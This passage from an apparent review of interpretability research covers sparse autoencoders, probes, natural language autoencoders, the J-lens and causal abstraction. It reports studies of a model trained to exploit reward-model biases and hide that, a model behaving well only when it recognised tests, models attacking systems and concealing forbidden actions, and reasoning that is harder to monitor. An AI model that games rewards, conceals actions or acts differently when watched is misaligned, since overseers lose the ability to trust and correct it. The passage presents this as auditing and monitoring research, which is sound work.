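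If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, it could move three days ahead by rotating a point through about 154 degrees, and Sunday would lead back to Monday without a special rule. An SAE could represent the circle with seven latents, one for each day. All seven might be easy to name, but none would show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, and the rotation depends on that order.

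Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* compares SAE latents to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, because each latent captures part of a curved shape. Curved shapes may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs. The range of hues, for example, forms a smooth circle with no natural dividing points, so one SAE might have latents for red and green where another has latents for orange and turquoise.

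Bushnaq describes a problem that would arise even if every feature had its own direction. In his example, a model has directions for 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions that stand for attributes such as size and furriness. We can describe an activation completely either as "elephant" or as a combination of 50 attributes. Adding the two descriptions gives twice the activation, so an SAE can't give both at full strength.

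The model could still use both. One circuit might read the "elephant" direction to recall facts about elephants, while another reads "furriness" to work out who will have an allergic reaction. In a graph made of animals, the allergy circuit would have up to 1,000 small connections, and in a graph made of attributes, the elephant circuit would have 50. A commenter objected that the attributes are the true units, since "elephant" is just a common combination of them. Bushnaq replied that this wouldn't make the elephant circuit easier to understand. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a model's circuits don't have to share one list of features. Bushnaq suggests finding the circuits first and then inferring the features from what those circuits read and write.

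### SAEs trained on random networks

Hewitt and Liang checked probes by training them on meaningless labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) devised a similar check for SAEs. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both the original and the randomized models.

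Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE and then judge from each description whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell to about chance when every occurrence of a token was given a new random vector.

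Random networks can produce readable latents because text is already sparse. Suppose a token's vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ lists a few active properties and the columns of $D$ are their directions. A random layer with weights $W$ turns this into

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few properties are active, so an SAE can correctly find a latent for the word "lion" even though the network has learned nothing about lions.

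The scores did not reflect the range of tokens each latent responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, as would be expected if those latents represented more abstract properties, whereas latents in the random models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. The gap in scores between trained and random models was also wider for the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues saw in their shuffled one-layer model. Heap and colleagues' result means that a high average description score is not evidence of learned computation, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

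### Random directions in the SAE itself

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of them in each activation. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features, and the correct target for how many should be active at once.

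When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

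They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while limiting what parts of them could learn. One version kept its output directions fixed at random values, another did the same with its detecting vectors, and a third let its output directions move only slightly from their random starting points. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents.

| Version | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
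|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Output directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random output directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random detecting vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying Parisians speak French. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their restricted SAEs match fully trained ones on the standard measures. In a test of descriptions, the SAE kept near its random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

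These results are a serious problem for the measures, but the restricted versions match full training less closely than the headline comparison suggests. That comparison uses the best restricted version for each measure, and no single version does well on all of them. Guessing already scores 0.5 on the concept test, and an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages success in changing one fact and in preserving the others. Full training adds 0.22 to this baseline on the editing test, while random output directions add only 0.05. On both tests, random detecting vectors add about 0.14, compared with 0.22 for full training.

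The version with the best editing score is also much less random than its name suggests. Its output directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A vector of length 1 can meet this condition and still have a component of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6$ in a direction learned from the data. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the random part will be almost perpendicular to any given feature, so the learned part can point toward a useful one. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the free component to 0.31, editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and concept prediction from 0.66 to 0.64. Much of the performance remained, so the concern does too, but the drop shows that these SAEs had learned something from the data.

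Two of the restricted versions could also learn their detecting vectors freely. Latents are described by when they activate, which depends on those vectors, so good descriptions are not very surprising for these two versions. With random detecting vectors, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents had description scores above 0.7.

Some other standard measures have simpler faults. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found two measures on which an SAE could score lower the longer it trained.

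### Better SAEs, or larger ones?

Many researchers have responded by changing the SAE. The Matryoshka design, for example, reduces absorption. But on the artificial data with common and rare features, it did no better overall than BatchTopK or JumpReLU. It found slightly more features of medium frequency and missed some of the most common ones.

A method's settings can matter more than its design. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 artificial features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but 23.4% with 50. Another method, which sets targets for how often latents should be active, recovered all the features when its targets covered the right range of frequencies and 3.9% when they did not. Researchers can look up the correct settings for artificial data but have to guess them for a language model.

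Peng and colleagues defend ordinary SAEs with a mathematical theory. They assume that a model builds every activation from a fixed set of $M$ atomic features:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of atom $i$, $z_i(x)$ is how active it is on text $x$, and at most $K$ atoms are active at once. If the texts combine the atoms in enough different ways, this description is the only efficient one. No other exact description can use fewer active features per text, and one with a shorter list of features would need at least $2K$ active features for some texts.

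An SAE with $m$ latents is usually too small to hold all the atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that it will still recover the most common ones, provided that its error is close to the lowest possible and it allows the right number of active latents. If the atoms are numbered from most to least common and atom $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, the guarantee covers every atom for which

$$p_i\ \ge\ C\sum_{j>m}p_j$$

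where $C$ is a constant. In other words, an atom must be common compared with everything the SAE has no room for. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, an SAE with 100 times as many latents is guaranteed only about 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than this.

The theory explains splitting with an example about pets. An SAE that has only one latent for pets will use it for "pet". With two, it does best with "pet dog" and "pet cat", so the general latent disappears. With three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the theory is right, general latents lost in medium-sized SAEs should return in larger ones.

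This happened with the letter "a". An SAE with 131,072 latents again had a general latent that activated on 93% to 100% of the examples in each group, alongside separate latents for "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so too strict a limit on active latents may have caused most of the splitting.

Two other predictions held. About 70% of the latent directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had close matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal components, the directions of greatest variation, shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%. Peng and colleagues also argue that groups of ordinary latents can form curves, and they show small sets that together trace out dates and colors. If they are right,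 a circle of weekdays would not rule out atomic features, although researchers would still have to work out which latents belong together.

These tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so that a search engine can compare it with others. No later layers use this vector, so the tests don't show whether a text-generating model computes with the same atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Training the same series of SAEs on an untrained embedding model would also help, since regularities in the text could be what makes latents persist across sizes.

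### How much of the charge stands

The claim that latents are only products of the method doesn't fit the evidence. Many latents reappear in nearly all of 95 independently trained SAEs, and these carry most of the information that GPT-2 needs for its predictions. Replacing "Texas" latents with "California" ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku name California's capital, which would be unlikely if the latents had nothing to do with how the model works.

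The objection that features are products of the method does apply when an SAE is treated as an inventory of a model's features. Changing the SAE's size, sparsity limit or random initialization changes the list, and a general latent can fail to activate on some examples that fit its description. Even if the atomic theory holds for language models, it implies only that an SAE of a given size will find the common features.

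In several of these studies, SAEs were less reliable for rare features. They missed rare features in artificial data, and unstable latents in GPT-2 were active less than half as often as stable ones. This is a problem for safety audits, because the behavior auditors most want to find may hardly occur in the text used to train the SAE. Researchers can be more confident in a latent if it reappears in SAEs with different sizes and random initializations, has no counterpart in a randomized copy of the model, and changes the output as its description predicts.

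Even if a latent passed these tests, the model might not process its direction differently from others. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes a direct test. A researcher receives five real SAE directions and five invented ones with similar properties, and has to use the model's behavior to tell them apart, without looking up which texts activate them. This may be possible, because toy models of superposition suggest that a network corrects small errors along its own feature directions but not along arbitrary ones.

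## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

Whether an SAE is useful is a separate question from whether its latents are the model's own features. Until the end of 2024, researchers mostly compared SAEs with one another, by how well they rebuilt activations from a few latents. In 2025 several groups tested SAEs and simpler methods on the same practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually did better.

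### Detecting a known property

A probe can take an SAE's latents as input instead of the raw activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps on 113 yes-or-no datasets. In one, the task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, and in another, whether the first half of a text implied the second. For each dataset, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, including logistic regression, the usual linear probe.

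They expected SAE probes to have an advantage when examples were scarce, one answer was rare, many labels were wrong, or the test texts differed from the training texts. A probe that can use only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They did not expect SAE probes to win when data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation.

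They measured what a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to an existing set of tools. For each dataset, they picked the classifier that did best on validation examples and recorded its AUROC on separate test examples, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. Suppose the classifier picked without SAE probes scores 0.90 on the test examples. If an SAE probe does better on the validation examples but scores only 0.88 on the test examples, adding SAE probes has lowered the result by 0.02. SAE probes brought no advantage in any of the difficult conditions, and newer SAE designs did not do significantly better than older ones.

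SAE probes win less often when the ordinary probes they are compared with can also use the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes in 19.6% of cases, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% after the researchers added a baseline with an attention step that could draw on all the tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that some earlier positive results for SAE classifiers also relied on a comparison with last-token probes.

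The experiment was biased against SAEs because it used the same layer for every dataset. If a model represents a concept with a few latents at one layer and many weakly related ones at another, testing at the second layer will hurt a probe limited to 16 latents more than one without that limit. This seems unlikely to explain such a consistent result across 113 datasets, but ruling it out would require repeating the test at several layers.

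Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a single safety task. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user wanted to do harm. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and harmless requests containing harmful text, such as asking for the number of words in a dangerous request. They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests containing harmful text that the probes had not seen.

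The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and above 0.999 on new kinds. The best single latent could not fit even the training examples. Probes on several latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse on new kinds, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activation scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the new ones. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the drop on new prompts only slightly, to 0.039.

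It is less clear what the result implies about SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence. If it isn't, even a perfect SAE might do worse than a linear probe. Alternatively, this SAE may have lacked some of the right latents, or it may have had equally good latents for accidental patterns in the training data. In hindsight, the team was much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. Whatever the explanation, a linear probe can still be used to detect harmful requests, and it takes much less compute.

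### Changing what a model writes

Steering has a simple baseline as well. A researcher collects activations from texts with some property and from texts without it, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v=\mu_{\text{with}}-\mu_{\text{without}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the residual stream pushes the model toward the property. Computing $v$, a difference in means, takes minutes and requires no second network.

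AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, compared ways of steering Gemma models toward a concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and SAE latents were not competitive. Smith and colleagues cite this result as one of several negative results that influenced their decision to do less work on SAEs.

Lamsiyah and colleagues reported a 2026 test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward a chosen language, with a score that combined writing in the right language and giving a relevant answer. The difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from the residual stream and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. However, the two methods intervened at different layers (20 and 25), so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

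Simple directions have also done at least as well as SAE latents in real safety work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAE latents did not beat it, although researchers had hoped that SAEs would find cleaner directions for this kind of use.

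### Can we trust the scores?

Most new SAE designs differ only slightly from earlier ones, and researchers judge them with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Chanin audited six of its measures. Two of them train probes on a few latents. One uses 5 datasets, and the newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. A third scores automated descriptions of latents. Another, RAVEL, tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues used it on their partly random SAEs.

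The other two derive from the professor-and-nurse experiment by Marks and colleagues. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased probe, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It then ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, and ablates the latents that matter most to one probe. With a good SAE, this should damage that probe without affecting the others.

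Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must score at least about $3.93\,s$ apart for the difference to be reliable.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
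| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the TPP test in the last row, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for the difference to be meaningful.

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. As mentioned earlier, SAEs could score lower on SCR and TPP the longer they trained. With 500 latents ablated, an untrained SAE scores better than a trained one on both tests. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. When many latents were ablated, SCR scores tended to be lower for the SAEs that had recovered those features better. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

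The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly not due to chance, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best with each seed. A ranking based on one training run per variant would probably have been due to the random seed.

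This undermines many claims that one SAE design is slightly better than another, but it does little to weaken the evidence against SAEs in the comparison with ordinary probes. That is because the most reliable test in the audit, sae-probes, was developed from the study in which SAE probes failed to help.

### Looking for what nobody has labeled

In every test that SAEs lost, someone had already decided what to look for. *Position* (2025), by Peng and others, argues that results on SAEs seem to conflict because SAEs are poor tools for acting on known concepts but powerful ones for discovering unknown concepts.

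In the DeepMind experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues looked at which latents best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones while preparing their data. One of the best seemed to detect question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the linear probe's success depended partly on training data that had been cleaned with the help of an SAE. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

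Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labeled grammatical. Others showed that in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a period and the human ones with a space. But they could find the same faults by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe, so the SAE made the search easier but wasn't necessary. However, a single probe mixes all the patterns together, so it might miss one that was only the second or third most important.

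This makes the defence of SAEs reasonable but hard to test. There is no obvious way to score discoveries, and a person who finds something with an SAE can rarely show that nobody would have found it without one.

### An audit with a known answer

One way to test discovery methods is to hide something in a model and see who finds it. Marks and others did this in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a secret objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, used a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first stage of its training used invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training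 taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Researchers who had not been told the secret then investigated the original model, and SAEs were among the tools that helped them uncover it. This is a better result for SAEs than any of the probing tests. But searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so the SAE may have worked mainly as another way to search that data.

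A follow-up by Bricken and others, which replaced the human investigators with AI agents, supports this suspicion. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without them. Someone auditing a real model would not know which rare documents to include in the SAE's training data.

### Describing an activation in sentences

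Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the idea of rebuilding an activation but replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Both train to reduce

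$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. Copies that have never received an activation in place of a word produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. The NLAs then explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80%.

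The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words.

False statements are a more serious problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Such errors can survive training because they help with reconstruction, since even the wrong chronicle indicates that the subject is Korean history. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right subject and then unrelated claims. They recommend trusting themes over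 details, and trusting claims that recur at several neighboring tokens.

We can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about what a model is thinking need other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyming-couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, where the NLA's description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between these activations to the model's own activation changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

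NLAs also led to a discovery during testing of Opus 4.6, when an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for, and find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

### NLAs and SAEs on the same audit

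Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the secret objective. This time they trained an SAE and an NLA on general text without the invented documents, and gave AI agents different combinations of tools. Agents with an NLA could identify the root cause even without access to the model's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any combination. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model's biases.

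The comparison is limited because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes. It has already been trained on information about the Oxford study, so its descriptions might mention the study because of that training rather than because of the activation. But descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer, with the same starting knowledge, did not mention reward models, so the activation does seem to matter. It also means that an auditor who picks the wrong layer could miss the secret.

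A simpler method, searching the training data, won in the one condition where agents could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented documents. Many agents queried "reward model" and found the answer almost at once, and the NLA was close to a distraction. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect a habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of individual habits the agents found.

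NLAs take a lot of compute to use as well as to train. A description can run to nearly 500 tokens, so describing every activation in a 1,000-token reply could produce almost half a million tokens of text, some of it false.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a way around the false claims. Its model writes example texts that should strongly activate a direction, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check a text by running it through the original model and measuring the activation. For Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts matched unseen activations better than an NLA's descriptions or texts found by searching a corpus, and they activated 89% of the SAE latents held out from training. The method identified the concepts behind steering directions about as well as NLAs. But the check confirms only that a text activates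 the direction. Someone still has to work out what the texts have in common, which is the same problem that led earlier researchers to misread BERT's neurons.

### The J-lens

In 2026 Anthropic introduced the J-lens, the tool for translating directions into words that Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. It builds on an older tool called the logit lens. As *J-Space* explains, the logit lens takes the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final steps to it immediately:

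$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the last activation into a score for each token. The result shows what the model would predict if the remaining blocks added nothing, but a direction in an early layer may affect the output only after those blocks have transformed it.

The J-lens includes an estimate of that transformation. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that shows how much each number in a later activation changes when we slightly change each number in an earlier one. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of ready-made lenses for eight models, defines $J_\ell$ as the average of these matrices between layer $\ell$ and a later target layer. The lens multiplies the activation by this average before converting it into tokens:

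$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{target}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]\qquad\qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell)=W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)$$

When we ask the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it writes only "Austin", but we hope to see "Texas" among the top tokens in the middle layers.

Averaging keeps the effects that a direction has in most contexts and removes those that vary. If a direction raises a word's score by 0.6 in half of all texts and lowers it by 0.6 in the other half, the average is zero and the lens shows no effect. Some positions also have very noisy slopes that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in a later issue of *Circuits Updates*, reduced this problem by grouping similar activations, computing a Jacobian for each group and learning how to weight them. In practice, the weighting mostly discarded the bad groups. Their J++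 lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, accepts that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives access to it. The review predicts that the J-lens will be useful but limited, mainly for suggesting hypotheses when a model behaves strangely.

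| | SAE | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for one activation | A list of active latents | A few paragraphs of text | A ranked list of tokens |
| What researchers have to prepare | A trained encoder and decoder | Two trained language models | An average of slopes for each layer |
| Who names the concepts | A person or a model, afterwards | The verbalizer | Nobody, since tokens are already readable |
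| Characteristic weakness | Misses or merges concepts, especially rare ones | Invents details | Misses ideas that no single token expresses |

Nobody has yet compared all three with simple probes and prompts on a wide range of audits. The evidence that NLAs beat SAEs comes mainly from one artificial model and from the company that developed NLAs.

### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. They argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple methods, though they did not consider SAEs useless.

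By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had also moved away from their larger goal of reverse-engineering networks completely, writing that they were disappointed with their own and others' progress. The part of an activation that SAEs fail to reconstruct showed no sign of disappearing. Models can compensate for an ablated component, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Most existing methods also struggled with large models acting as agents and reasoning at length, the behavior that now mattered most.

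They also blamed their own way of working. For months they had improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction without knowing what a better score would let anyone do. They now recommend starting with a practical task, such as extracting a model's hidden goal, and trying the simplest methods before complicated ones. The plan still includes SAEs as a tool for discovery.

How convincing this is depends partly on what interpretability is for. Nanda and colleagues mainly want to make advanced AI safe, and they want their work to be useful within about ten years. A scientist who wants to know how networks compute could reasonably accept a method that doesn't outperform others on practical tasks for a long time. Nanda and colleagues still consider complete reverse-engineering one bet among several, but they think even that work should be validated on tasks.

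Anthropic, which had done more than any other company to promote SAEs, announced its own change in priorities on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the previous year it had moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

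Lindsey cites new demands more than disappointment. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team therefore wants to improve monitors that inspect activations directly, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalize.

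## Can two different explanations fit the same model?

Even if a circuit's latents reappear in every training run and change the output as expected from their names, a different circuit might pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers tend to assume a behavior has one correct mechanistic explanation. They tested the field's own standards and found that these do not guarantee a single explanation.

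### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction defines what it means for an algorithm to explain a network. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate values and a mapping that says which part of the network's activations holds each value. The researcher then takes two inputs and runs the algorithm on the first, but replaces one intermediate value with the value it has on the second input. The researcher does the same in the network, replacing the activations mapped to that value with the ones the network produces on the second input. If the algorithm and the network give the same output for every swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps on which they agree.

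Activation patching is a swap of this kind. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other methods in the same terms, including concept erasure, steering and sparse autoencoders.

A tiny network shows how two algorithms can both pass. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1:

$$r=\text{ReLU}(a-b)\qquad s=\text{ReLU}(b-a)\qquad t=\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

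$$u=r+s+t\qquad v=t\qquad y=u-v$$

| Inputs $a$, $b$ | First layer $r$, $s$, $t$ | Second layer $u$, $v$ | Output $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$", which match $r$ and $s$, and returns 1 if either is true. Another computes "at least one" and "both", which match $u$ and $v$, and returns 1 if only the first is true.

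We can run the inputs 1, 1 and swap in values from 1, 0. In the first algorithm, "$a$ without $b$" becomes true and the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the network, $r$ becomes 1, so $u=2$, $v=1$ and $y=1$. In the second algorithm, "both" becomes false and the answer again changes to 1. In the network, $v$ becomes 0 while $u$ stays at 1, so $y=1$. The network also matches both algorithms on all the other swaps, if we count an output of 1 or more as 1 and anything lower as 0.

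The test does rule out some algorithms. An algorithm that returns 1 whenever "at least one" and "both" differ is right on all four inputs. But if we run the input 1, 1 and replace the value of "at least one" with its value from 0, 0, this algorithm returns 1 and the network returns −1, which counts as 0.

The two algorithms that pass are easy to reconcile here, because the network performs a step of one and then a step of the other. A researcher who examined only one layer would have had a perfect score but an incomplete explanation.

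### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively for circuits. They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their inputs and activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

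They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network that match it under swaps. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different mappings onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit labelings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one valid circuit labeling. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

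These counts overstate the number of deeply different explanations, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two conflicting explanations. The circuit test is also easy to pass, since part of a network may compute XOR when run alone even if the full network relies on something else. But both algorithms still passed the stricter swap test.

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can search part of one. Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether all the neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz took a set of similar two-step questions, chose 12 neurons for each in a model with one to two billion parameters,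 and tested all 4,096 subsets. Each test gave the neurons in the subset the activations they have on the question's first step, such as who the main character is.

Across three models, changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this change alone. I doubt these are rival explanations. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so any subset with a large enough total could change the answer. Still, a set of neurons that changes an answer shouldn't be read as *the* circuit for it.

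Yavuz's other experiment shows how ablation can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller model cut its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed nothing. Their activations were nearly constant, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

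*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports several valid circuits for the same behavior, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in how researchers find and test circuits, and concludes that circuit-level evidence is not robust to such changes.

### Any algorithm in any network

So far, each intermediate value has corresponded to particular neurons. But trained networks usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers let the mapping use new variables instead. They translate the activations into these variables, swap values there, and translate back. The translation must be reversible, and most studies also require it to be linear, often a rotation.

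Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the second requirement the test becomes empty. If any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | True of text |
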